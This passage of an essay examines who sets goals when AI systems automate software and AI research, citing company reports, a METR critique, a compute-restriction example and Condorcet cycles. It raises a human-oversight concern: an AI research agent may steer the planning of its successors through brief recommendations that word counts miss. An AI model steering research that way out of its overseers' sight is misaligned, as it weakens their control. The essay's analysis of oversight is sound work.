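In the final stage, the engine is part of the product. A user asks for a new feature and the program adds it to itself. People oversee the engine and handle what it cannot, such as a requirement it has no way to meet.

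Frattini and colleagues haven't built this, and they call the scenario deliberately extreme. They presented it to four senior practitioners, three of whom gave it the top score for plausibility. The fourth, who leads AI engineering at an automotive company, gave it two out of five because they think some engineering knowledge can't be written down. Two said that parts of the industry already work roughly this way. Three of the four work specifically in AI, and the researcher who described the scenario also collected the scores. The practitioners rated only whether the scenario might happen, so the interviews are weak evidence that it will.

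In this scenario, users still set the goals, but there is no longer an engineer to notice when two users want incompatible things. Suppose a shopkeeper tells her invoicing program to send payments without her confirmation. Her accountant, who shares the account, tells it to require a second approval for any payment above £1,000. The program cannot follow both instructions for a payment of £2,000.

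Frattini and colleagues list the need to reconcile such requests as a problem for future research. The simplest rule would be to follow the latest request, but then the shopkeeper's next complaint would undo the accountant's safeguard. Another rule could give priority to safety measures, but somebody would have to define what counts as one. Under either rule, the people who write the engine's instructions set part of the goal for its users.

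### AI research done by AI

AI companies are trying to automate the work of building AI. This loop differs from the others because its output can become the next controller. Unlike an autoscaler, an AI system that does research may help train its replacement, so a mistake in the first system's goals could affect the second.

OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

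The company reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a very small share of the text its coding agents produced.

The first figure is good evidence that agents still need steering on longer tasks. The second is weaker, because a decision takes very few words. An agent might write 100,000 words of code and test results, then one sentence recommending the next experiment. If researchers usually follow the recommendation, the agent is doing much of the planning, but the word count will hardly reflect it.

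Anthropic's position is similar. According to The Decoder, the company's June 2026 report outlines three futures: progress stalls, AI does more of the work while people keep control of its direction, or AI systems improve themselves fully. Anthropic places itself on the second path. It also says human code review has become the bottleneck. That gives the company a reason to automate review too, which would move its engineers up another level.

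Anthropic has also studied Claude Code sessions among users in many occupations. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. This matches the usual division between an outer and an inner loop, but the finding describes customers giving Claude tasks, not how Anthropic runs its own research.

All these statements are companies' accounts of themselves, and outsiders have found fault with at least one earlier account. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and thought it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey of how people used the model was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. It also thought the report did not account for how much research could speed up before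 it was fully automated. During that speed-up, people might still make every important decision but have less and less time for each.

OpenAI's figures also show that a decision by a company's leaders can have less effect than it seems to. On 7 August the company restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, because of signs that it might be dangerously good at hacking. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

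The restriction was meant to make work on Astra safer, and it may have. Slowing AI research as a whole would have required limiting the total.

### Whose goals count

OpenAI says that highly capable AI must be democratically governed, with a meaningful voice for people everywhere. For now, people who work at OpenAI set its research priorities. Humans can therefore make the decisions while almost everyone affected by them has no say.

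In 2018 the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan proposed "society-in-the-loop", which he described as a person in the loop plus a social contract. A person in the loop, such as an engineer who approves a repair, can judge whether a system did what its owner wanted. But she has no special authority to decide how a self-driving car should divide risk between its passengers and pedestrians, because their interests conflict. Rahwan wanted those groups to negotiate the trade-off and have a way to check that the machine operates as agreed.

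A diagram of a control loop has an arrow for the setpoint, but neither the diagram nor the engineers' terms specify who is entitled to choose it.

One difficulty is turning an agreed goal into a quantity that a machine can measure. A city might agree that its traffic lights should be fair to pedestrians and then program them to keep the average wait at a crossing below 30 seconds. The lights could meet this target by changing often and giving each pedestrian very little time to cross. An elderly man who needs 20 seconds to cross would be worse off, even though the average wait is short.

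People may also fail to agree on any stable goal. Suppose the city's residents fall into three equal groups, each with its own order of preference for whose journeys the lights should shorten:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Cars | Buses | Pedestrians |
| Bus passengers | Buses | Pedestrians | Cars |
| Pedestrians | Pedestrians | Cars | Buses |

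Two groups out of three prefer cars to buses, two prefer buses to pedestrians, and two prefer pedestrians to cars. If the lights favour cars and the city votes on a change, pedestrians win. Buses can beat pedestrians at the next vote, and cars can beat buses at the one after. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. An outer loop that took its setpoint from such votes would never settle, even if every vote were fair and everybody understood the question.

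The city could stop the cycle by requiring a three-quarters majority for any change. No proposal would get more than two thirds, so the lights would keep favouring whichever group they favoured when the rule took effect. The officials who first programmed the lights would then have set the goal for everyone.
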